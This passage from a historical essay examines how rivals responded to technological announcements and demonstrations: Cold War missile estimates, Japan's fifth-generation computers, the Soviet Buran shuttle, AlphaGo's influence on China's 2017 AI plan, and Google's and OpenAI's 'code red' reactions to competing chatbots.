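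The mistaken forecasts alone do not explain the buildup, because McNamara recalled recommending the 1,000 Minutemen in November 1962, more than a year after the estimate had come down. New missiles took five to seven years to produce and deploy, so the Pentagon had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s. It worked out what Soviet factories could produce by then and prepared for what McNamara called the "most probable worst case". Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought that about 400 Minutemen might be enough, but McNamara suspected that he had planned for the most probable case instead. The Air Force wanted 3,000, and one of its generals had asked for 10,000.

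Satellite photographs had corrected the count of existing Soviet missiles, but they could not show what the Soviet government would decide in 1965. Congress also pushed constantly for more nuclear weapons, according to McNamara, and the Eisenhower administration had already begun both missile programmes. The missile gap therefore explains some of the urgency of 1961 better than it explains the size of the final force.

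### Japan announces a new generation of computers

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its plan for "fifth generation" computers to an international conference in Tokyo. The machines were to draw conclusions from large stores of facts and rules, using many processors at once. Nobody had built one, so MITI had no machine to demonstrate.

Foreign governments responded anyway. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European delegations concluded from the conference that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. The European Commission set up ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology, and Britain set up its own, Alvey. The report was an evaluation carried out for the Japanese project, so it may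 overstate the project's influence. But *Project START*, an article in a leading American computing journal, also describes both programmes as responses to the Japanese one.

It says the same of MCC, a research consortium of American companies. The Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that MCC planned to concentrate on the areas Japan had targeted, and put the cost of a Japanese project that included speech recognition and supercomputers at $450 million. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (formerly ARPA), started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. If the figures are comparable, this American response cost roughly twice as much as the Japanese project. Britain planned to spend about £350 million on Alvey.

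The announcement was credible because of Japanese firms' record in cars and consumer electronics. An American assessment written when Strategic Computing was new, and later published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), said that experience in other industries gave reason to worry, but also suggested that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress. Stewart McClure, the Senate clerk, had seen a similar opportunity in Sputnik.

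The worry turned out to be exaggerated, and Japan did not come to dominate the computer industry. The project built parallel machines for logical reasoning before it ended in 1992, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly.

Still, European governments did learn a way of organising research from Japan, which they copied before anyone knew whether it would work for this project. Until the conference, companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact with one another. Afterwards, governments made it standard to fund joint research at an early stage, before the companies began competing to sell products.

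### A shuttle that made no economic sense

The United States approved its space shuttle in 1972, largely on the promise of cheaper launches. On 17 February 1976, the Soviet government ordered a counterpart, later known as Buran, five years before the American shuttle first reached orbit in April 1981.

Soviet analysts inferred that the American space shuttle must have a military purpose because they could not explain its planned payloads or find any savings. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* (2020) quotes Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the leading Soviet space research institute, on the payloads. The Americans had been launching less than 150 tons a year and bringing nothing back, but now planned 60 flights a year, which would carry 1,770 tons up and 820 tons down. Mozzhorin's institute calculated that the shuttle would save no money, and suspected that the Americans wanted to test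 laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them home for adjustment.

The analysts were right about the shuttle's economics. It flew a little over 130 times in thirty years and never became cheap. But they wrongly assumed that the Americans also knew it wouldn't, when NASA had convinced itself of an unrealistic forecast.

The Space Review's *Target Moscow* (2020) recounts a more dramatic explanation from two mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze. They looked for something the shuttle did better than an ordinary rocket. It was no better at lifting cargo, because the orbiter made up about two thirds of the mass that reached orbit. But on its way down it could glide about 2,000 kilometres to one side of its path, compared with at most 500 for a capsule. It could therefore take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the Earth once and land back at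 the base. They concluded that the shuttle was mainly meant for such missions, and that on one of them it could dive into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and climb away.

They supported this with an American report that described the Defense Department as an important user of the shuttle, but they relied on a mistranslation and thought it said the main user. They also overlooked that the shuttle's cargo doors were on its back and could not open during the dive. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, whose bureau was to build Buran's airframe, called the study "nonsense".

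This study can't have persuaded the Soviet leadership to build Buran, though several veterans of the programme later said it had. The mathematicians' director did not sign it until 24 March 1976, and the historian Bart Hendrickx noted in 2007 that the decision had come five weeks earlier (Day 2019, *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*). At most, the study reassured officials who had already decided.

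The decree is better evidence of their motive. Its first stated aim for Buran was to counteract the adversary's military use of space, and it required a vehicle that could carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American specification. In June 1974 Mozzhorin's institute and five others had concluded that such a vehicle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. Its economic value had not improved by 1976, so the most likely reason for the decision is fear of what the Americans intended. But most accounts of how that fear reached the leadership are memoirs, and the date of the institute's own military study is unknown.

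One Soviet participant, quoted by the National Space Society, said the Soviets copied the American shuttle "without a full understanding of its mission". Others reasoned that the Americans were pragmatic and clever, so if they were spending so much, they must have seen a use that Soviet experts had missed. *Fighting for Lemons* models this inference, but in this case the Americans had overestimated the prize too. Buran, the Soviet shuttle, took a large part of the Soviet space budget for about a decade. It flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

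### Capabilities and intentions

These cases show that a rival can be strongly motivated without a demonstration, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because announcements and rumours that nobody acted on leave few traces.

In each case the rival knew one thing reasonably well and guessed another. Soviet analysts knew roughly what the shuttle could carry, but guessed at its purpose. MITI had told foreign governments what Japan intended, and they guessed that it would succeed. The Americans knew that the Soviet missile's rocket worked, but were guessing when they estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union meant to build.

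Planners can work out how large a response to a known capability needs to be. If an opponent has 25 launchers, they can estimate how much damage those launchers could do and how many missiles on their own side would survive. They can't set such a limit when guessing about intentions, because the opponent could always be planning something worse. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States had to be conservative about both the capabilities and the intentions of an aggressor. If two governments each prepare for the most the other could build, both will build more than the other's actual plans require. Each new factory then raises the other side's estimate of the worst case.

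One could object that all these rivals had information, even if it was poor. Fission was a German discovery, and Japan had overtaken foreign competitors in other industries. On this view, the governments responded to evidence as the physicists at Farm Hall did, and there is no separate motivational effect.

The objection is correct that V rose largely because of beliefs about the other side. False information about a rival can be enough to get a programme funded, but engineers still need information about the technology itself. The belief that Germany was building a bomb helped secure funding for the American factories that separated uranium isotopes, but it was no help in working out how to separate them.

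The distinction between beliefs about feasibility and beliefs about a rival's intentions is not perfectly sharp, because a rival's effort is weak evidence that a technology is feasible. Germany's interest in uranium, for example, may have made a bomb seem more plausible to some Americans. But mistakes about intentions can last much longer than mistakes about feasibility, which experiments soon expose, as they did with cold fusion. The Soviets feared that the American shuttle would dive on Moscow, and it had been flying for seven years without doing so by the time Buran flew.

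## AlphaGo in China: published methods and televised matches

Rivals had much less to guess about with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because its makers published the method before the matches that made it famous. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, described the program in the journal *Nature* on 28 January 2016. Between 9 and 15 March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was among the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in all three games. Engineers could learn from the paper, while most other people noticed only the matches, so the dates offer a rough way to separate what AlphaGo taught rivals from what it provoked them to do.

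### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. Judging a position is also harder than in chess. A chess program can make a fair estimate by adding up the values of the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on the stones around it.

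In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) tackled both problems with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. A *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself. A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games that the program had played against itself.

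A *tree search* combines the two. AlphaGo explores many possible continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest score

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a move with Q = 0.52 and P = 0.4 that the search has tried nine times scores 0.56. A move with Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3 that it has tried once scores 0.60, so the search tries that one next. At the end of each continuation, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from the same position. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

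AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015, using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before, and Silver and colleagues noted that people had expected this to take at least another decade. The paper therefore showed that it could be done and explained how.

Lee Sedol was a far stronger player than Fan, though, and Chinese experts had disagreed about who would win. In *围棋人机大战* ("The human-machine Go battle"), written for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected their reactions to the first game. Wang Yongtian, a professor in Beijing and a Go enthusiast, had expected Lee Sedol to win. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, had bet on the machine. The physicist Pan Jianwei thought computers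 were bound to win eventually at any game with clear rules. Wang learned something new from the match about what was feasible, but Liu can have learned very little.

### Copying the program

At least one competitor reacted to the paper before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. On 1 March 2016 the Japanese company Dwango announced that it would add deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to Zen, an established Go program, in order to challenge AlphaGo. That November the new version, DeepZenGo, won one of three games against Cho Chikun, a veteran champion, while running on a single machine.

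Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, made faster progress. Its program Fine Art won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, beating DeepZenGo in the final. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie even though Ke started with a two-stone advantage. Tencent had founded its AI laboratory in April 2016, a month after Lee Sedol's defeat, so the match may have helped persuade the company to assign engineers to computer Go. The engineers could learn how to build a strong program from the AlphaGo paper.

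DeepMind published a simpler method in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two and learned entirely by playing itself. Within days the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. DeepMind had not released AlphaGo Zero's trained weights, and Pascutto estimated that recomputing them on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. Volunteers lent their computers to train Leela Zero, and it came third in an international tournament for Go programs in China in April 2018. Facebook trained a program called ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 graphics processors. By May 2018 ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four leading Korean professionals.

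Anyone who could read the papers could learn the method, but how soon they could use it depended on their access to computers. DeepMind also published material for human players. When it retired AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match, it said it would release 50 games the program had played against itself, according to the American Go Association's *In surprise announcement, AlphaGo retires; DeepMind to release 50 self-play games* (2017).

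### What Chinese audiences saw

More than 280 million people in China watched Lee Sedol's games against AlphaGo, according to Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. The match almost certainly caused the spike, because slower influences such as industrial policy would not produce a jump at that moment.

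Far fewer people in China could watch Ke Jie. Censors blocked Google's online broadcast, according to *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017). A directive that circulated online banned live coverage in any form, even text commentary. It came shortly before the first game, according to *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017). International Business Times quotes a version of it from China Digital Times, a website that publishes leaked censorship orders. The result still became known, as local news outlets and social media reported the match widely (Fortune, 2017). After the first defeat, many internet users called Ke a hero (Sixth Tone, 2017).

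Ding suggests that the government may have feared a blow to national pride, since Go began in China. It may also have objected to the organiser, Google, because the match was good publicity for a company whose main services China had long blocked. Whatever the reason, officials who wanted to use the match to rally the country would hardly have stopped people from watching it.

### The plan of July 2017

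China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, less than two months after Ke's last game. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for three dates.

| Year | Standing that China aimed for | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Related industries (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 | Over 1,000 |
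| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 | Over 5,000 |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1,000 | Over 10,000 |

Ding cites an industry forecast that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. It would have to more than double every year to reach 150 billion by 2020. After that, growth of a little over 20 per cent a year would be enough.

The plan covered medicine, farming, courts, policing and defence, among much else. Rogier Creemers writes in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that it was "not a moonshot", because the Moon landing had one clear objective and the plan was closer to a wish list. Its opening section, on why China had to act, refers to other countries' AI strategies, the need for new sources of growth and the ageing population, but does not mention AlphaGo. It also acknowledges that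 China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Three months later, Ding notes, the science ministry announced a project to develop hardware that published papers could not supply, a neural-network chip with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of a chip from the American company Nvidia.

### Kai-Fu Lee's "Sputnik moment"

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee argues that AlphaGo's victories were China's "Sputnik Moment" for artificial intelligence. He writes that Lee Sedol's defeat set off intense excitement about AI in China overnight, and that the government issued its AI plan soon after Ke Jie's defeat. Chinese investors then supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than American investors for the first time. Kai-Fu Lee concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik,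 but says that it spurred Chinese technology companies to act.

The comparison was already in print a year earlier. Four days after the plan came out, Clark (2017) wrote in an AI newsletter that AlphaGo had been China's Sputnik moment and had helped to provoke the new strategy. Clark cited an article in The New York Times, which was also the basis of Quartz's report and of Ding's remark about a "Sputnik moment". The article relied on two professors who had advised the government on AI. In the version reprinted as AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, they say that the event "paved the way for a new flow of funds", while the phrase "a sort of Sputnik moment" comes from the newspaper's paraphrase. The apparent agreement among several sources therefore rests largely on the testimony of two unnamed advisers. They were in a good position to know, but they may also have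 preferred a dramatic story to an account of routine policymaking.

Kai-Fu Lee's investment figures show the order of events but don't establish cause. His book treats the 2017 funding as a response to the government's call, but the government published its plan more than halfway through that year. Ding reports that China gained more AI companies and more AI investment from 2014 to 2016 than in all previous years combined, which suggests that the boom began before AlphaGo was famous. Large companies were certainly working on AI before then. Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013 and hired Andrew Ng, a prominent Stanford researcher, in 2014. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) also says that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

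### Plans that were already under way

Chinese documents make it possible to check what the government was doing before each match.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | State Council issues its "Internet Plus" policy |
| 28 January 2016 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo's method |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| 1 September 2016 | Experts meet to draft an AI strategy for 2030 |
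| October 2016 | White House publishes the first of three AI reports |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes a national megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | State Council releases its AI plan |

On the day of AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol, Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told Gao and colleagues that the academy was already launching an "AI 2.0" plan to seize the technological high ground. The draft of China's next five-year plan, which had gone to the national legislature a few days earlier, also named AI as a new source of growth. Neither can have been a response to the win. DeepMind's January paper could have encouraged both, but the interest predated the paper. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had proposed a national AI project called China Brain in March 2015. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020)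 gives the dates of the State Council's plan as 2015–2030, following a paper by some of the people who worked on the plan. The start date may mean that they began work in 2015, but it is weak evidence of that.

The three-year plan of May 2016 came two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but its text, in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, never mentions AlphaGo and presents the plan as a way to carry out the Internet Plus policy of 2015. It called for computing clusters for deep learning and an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018. The sums in the 2017 plan look less startling beside that figure, although the two plans measured different things. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) calls the 2017 plan China's first official AI policy, overlooking the 2016 plan.

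The 2016 plan was less ambitious in one respect, because it aimed only to catch up with other countries. The wish to lead the world by 2030 appeared soon afterwards. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) describes a meeting at the engineering academy on 1 September 2016. The science ministry had commissioned the academy to draw up a strategy for leading AI development in 2030. The experts intended the strategy to cover AI based on big data, group intelligence, perception and reasoning across media, hybrid intelligence and unmanned systems. The State Council's plan lists almost the same fields.

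Ke Jie's defeat came nearly nine months after that meeting, so it cannot explain the plan's central goal or its research agenda. The State Council completed the text on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke's last game. The match might have sped up the final approval or helped secure more money, as the two professors implied. Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to have influenced the strategy from the start, but the academy's work had begun before it.

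Economic policy is a simpler explanation for much of the plan. China's population was ageing and its growth was slowing, so it had reasons to want automation regardless of AlphaGo. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to a broader strategy of finding new drivers of growth and to the 2015 industrial policy Made in China 2025. Ding also thinks economic benefit was the main immediate reason China pursued AI, and notes that the government had been funding technological megaprojects since 2006.

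### American reports and Chinese ministries

The Obama administration's reports on AI, published in late 2016, may also have been an influence. Baidu searches for AI rose sharply when the first report appeared in October. Ding cites analysts who saw similarities between the reports and the State Council's plan, and suggests that American policy may have provided a template. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* also finds the two countries' AI policies highly similar.

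The Chinese experts had begun drafting in September, so the White House reports cannot have started the process. They could have affected the final text, and the plan's description of the strategies of "major developed countries" as a reason for China to act supports this idea. If this influence was important, the Chinese government was responding partly to what others had announced they would do, as European governments did to Japan's fifth-generation computers. But similarities between the plan and the reports are poor evidence of influence on their own, because two governments that ask experts about the same technology are likely to hear similar advice about chips, data and training. Ding also warns that foreigners may be assuming that Chinese officials would react as they themselves would.

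Rivalry inside the Chinese government also mattered. The 2016 plan had given responsibility for AI to four agencies, but the 2017 plan put a new coordinating office under the science ministry. Triolo and Webster, two of Creemers's co-authors, think the ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. AlphaGo would have given its officials a convenient argument, much as Sputnik gave Stewart McClure one for an education bill, but none of these accounts quotes an official making it.

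### Where AlphaGo's influence is visible

The most direct sign of influence comes from the armed forces. According to Ding, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in an April 2016 workshop on the Lee Sedol match and its implications for military command. The workshop's title named AlphaGo, so the connection does not have to be inferred from the date. The participants treated a win at Go as information about whether computers could help commanders make decisions. But the Chinese military had already begun to put more money into AI after the US Defense Department announced a new technology strategy in 2014.

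*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), Pan Yunhe's case for AI 2.0, published that December, also mentions AlphaGo. It lists the win among several breakthroughs that had raised expectations, alongside larger changes such as the spread of sensors and the demand for better transport and medicine. Pan explains AlphaGo's method accurately, then describes another DeepMind system, which had improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by adjusting their fans and cooling. This technical lesson had an obvious use, since Pan wrote that many Chinese data centres needed something similar. But AlphaGo had not convinced Pan that machines would soon match human abilities in general, which Pan considered unlikely within 60 years.

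The government was slower to change its priorities. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists a national science plan of 28 July 2016 in which AI was already a key element. Yet the government did not include AI among the 15 megaprojects it chose that month, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and added it only in February 2017. Stalin, by contrast, had reorganised the Soviet atomic project two weeks after Hiroshima. By February the experts had been drafting for five months, the White House had published its reports, and AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Any of these could have prompted the decision. Lee Sedol's defeat probably made it easier for Chinese officials to win support for an AI programme they were already preparing, but the megaproject's timing does not suggest that the defeat caused a sudden change in policy.

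## ChatGPT and Google's code red: learning what users want

In the AlphaGo matches, Google owned the program and others reacted to it. Google was the one reacting after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI, a much smaller company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to in a web browser. Three weeks later, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared an emergency. Yet Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and had been testing a similar chatbot for years.

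### What Google already had

ChatGPT is built on the *Transformer*, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The design underpins every modern large language model, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). To interpret a word, a Transformer scores how relevant other words in the text are, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends in information from those words in proportion to their weights. A score of s gets a weight proportional to e^s. In "The cat slept because it was tired", suppose "cat" scores 2 for the word "it" and "slept" scores 0. Ignoring the other words, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the model draws mainly on "cat" to interpret "it". During training, the calculation can run for all the words at once, which lets developers use many chips in parallel and train on far more text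 than before.

Google also had a chatbot, which Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* traces to Meena, a side project that an engineer, Daniel De Freitas, started in about 2018. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, joined the project, and the team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA.

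De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives turned them down, in one case because the chatbot did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager. The two researchers left in late 2021 to found the company Character, which released its own chatbots the following year. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he claimed LaMDA was sentient.

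Google said that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. It also had the example of Microsoft, which in 2016 withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users got it to produce messages supporting Hitler. But current and former employees said that executives were also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which supplied most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, made in 2022. Caution and commercial interest were both reasons to wait, so we can't tell from the refusals alone which mattered more.

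### What ChatGPT taught Google

ChatGPT taught Google little about what was feasible. Entrepreneur reports that at a company meeting in mid-December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had "had LaMDA for a while". BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* says that chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean replied that Google had similar capabilities, but its reputation would suffer more if something went wrong.

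Rivals also had little to learn about the method, because OpenAI had published most of it in March 2022. People write good answers for a language model to imitate, then rank several of its own answers from best to worst. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the language model further to produce answers that this second model ranks highly.

ChatGPT's release was important for what it revealed about demand. OpenAI said a million people had signed up within five days. It had been selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020 without a similar rush. People were also asking ChatGPT the kinds of questions they would otherwise have typed into Google.

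Google's executives also learned how many mistakes the public would put up with. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, they had worried that a chatbot would give convincing but wrong answers. ChatGPT did so regularly, and people kept using it. In Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), employees say that Google's leaders decided the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments.

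This lesson from a start-up did not apply well to Google, which people judged more harshly, as Pichai and Dean had predicted. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes Google's embarrassment a year later when its image generator drew historically absurd Vikings and Nazis, and again when its AI recommended glue as a pizza topping.

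### From the code red to Gemini

It isn't clear who declared the code red. Pichai later denied issuing one, according to Search Engine Journal, but said other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, and confirmed that he had urged teams to move quickly. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. One team was asked in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2023).

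Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, at first through a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong". On 20 April Google announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The merged laboratory's first major language model, Gemini, followed in December.

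Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Some of the evidence supports this. According to an article carried by Fox Business, Google vice president Elizabeth Reid said the company had been demonstrating search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022. But Google had also considered a release that May and backed out. Without a competitor it could have backed out again, so a few months looks like the low end of how much ChatGPT sped up the release.

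PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks Google had a code red over ChatGPT but did not take OpenAI seriously enough. His criticism is more plausible for Google's models than for its release schedule, since Google took less than four months to open Bard but more than a year to announce a model that matched OpenAI's on a range of tests.

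Google also began to hold back research papers until it had turned the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. OpenAI had benefited from Google's openness about the Transformer. Because ChatGPT showed how valuable such research could be, later rivals could learn less from Google about its methods.

### Did Google lower its standards?

In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report that pressure to move faster might push safety concerns aside. The report was based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. According to a company presentation seen by The New York Times, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

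Google asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another said that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, according to an Insurance Journal article that drew on 18 current and former workers. In March two reviewers recommended blocking the release, Communications Today reported. Jen Gennai, who led their team, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, people familiar with the process said. Google kept working on Bard quickly after the launch. The Information found that legal reviews could start and end within a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare now took a week.

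Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar* quotes a spokesperson who said Google was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, and Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager, who said ethics had "taken a back seat".

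Most of the accusations come from anonymous employees, and people who dislike a decision are more likely to talk to reporters. Even so, Google's own account suggests that it relaxed its conditions for release. The company said that it often reassesses these conditions and that, because of the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Gennai's reply also suggests this, because if reviewers can't advise against releasing an experiment, calling a product an experiment removes one of the checks on it. In Google's favour, a waiting list is a sensible way to find faults that internal tests miss, and LaMDA in 2023 was presumably safer than Meena in 2020. But steady improvement over three years can't explain why Google changed its mind in the ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

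### Baidu and other companies that knew less

Microsoft acquired the capability by investing $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and put OpenAI's technology into Bing within weeks. Chinese companies could not acquire it this way, and they generally had less experience than Google with chatbots and less access to advanced chips.

Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and let invited users try it. That was 106 days after ChatGPT's release and five days before Bard opened. Robin Li, the chief executive, showed recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, admitted that the product wasn't perfect, and said that Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it. Alibaba and the image-recognition company SenseTime presented chatbots in April, and iFlytek followed in May.

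A lack of published methods had not held these companies back. The Transformer and OpenAI's training recipe were public, and by the end of 2021 Baidu and Huawei had each trained a language model with more parameters than GPT-3. But size is a poor guide to quality, and the papers left out much of the practical skill, such as how to choose example answers and how to instruct the people who rank the model's answers. From early 2023 Chinese engineers could also study Meta's Llama model, because its weights leaked soon after Meta gave them to researchers.

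Chips were a more serious problem, but mainly for later models. In October 2022 the United States had barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and sold it legally in China until the rules tightened a year later. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips, about $1 billion of it for delivery that year.

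Those orders suggest that the decision to spend had been missing, as does the arrival in 2023 of new companies such as Moonshot, Baichuan and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI. ChatGPT gave their investors reason to believe there was a market. But China required public chatbots to pass an official security assessment, and Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to everyone until 31 August.

Baidu reached a limited launch slightly sooner than Google even though it knew less. If knowledge had been the main constraint on a first release, Google should have been well ahead. For both companies, the decision to release seems to have mattered more than knowledge. However, Baidu was already experienced, and launch dates are not a measure of the chatbots' quality.

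### OpenAI's own code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). To make room for this work, OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Delaying advertising was costly because OpenAI was counting on it to help the company break even by 2030.

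Before Gemini 3 appeared, OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", one step below red on its internal scale, over the quality of ChatGPT, after users complained that its latest model seemed cold and overcautious. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus", according to Fortune (2025). An employee told Kahn and colleagues that other projects had been distracting people. Gemini 3 may therefore have influenced OpenAI partly by giving managers a good argument for something they already wanted to do.

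Gemini threatened ChatGPT's audience, but not immediately. In November 2025 Gemini's website received about 1.35 billion visits, 14 per cent more than in October, while ChatGPT's received about 5.84 billion, slightly fewer than before. Later in December Altman told Kantrowitz, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, that Gemini 3 had so far had less impact than OpenAI feared, although it had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products and strategy, as the Chinese model DeepSeek had earlier that year.

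Google attributed Gemini 3's performance partly to better *pre-training*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Many people in the industry had thought that this stage had few gains left, and Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. If the rumours were true, Gemini 3 was an existence proof of the kind Wiener described. It suggested that OpenAI's methods had caused its failures, not a limit of pre-training itself, but it did not show what Google had done differently.

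OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, in late January 2026. According to Windows Central, Altman said that earlier ones had lasted six to eight weeks and that he expected to declare one or two a year for a long time. On 9 February, Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) reported that Altman had told staff growth had recovered. CNBC reported that OpenAI would start testing advertisements that day, ten weeks after the memo that had postponed them.

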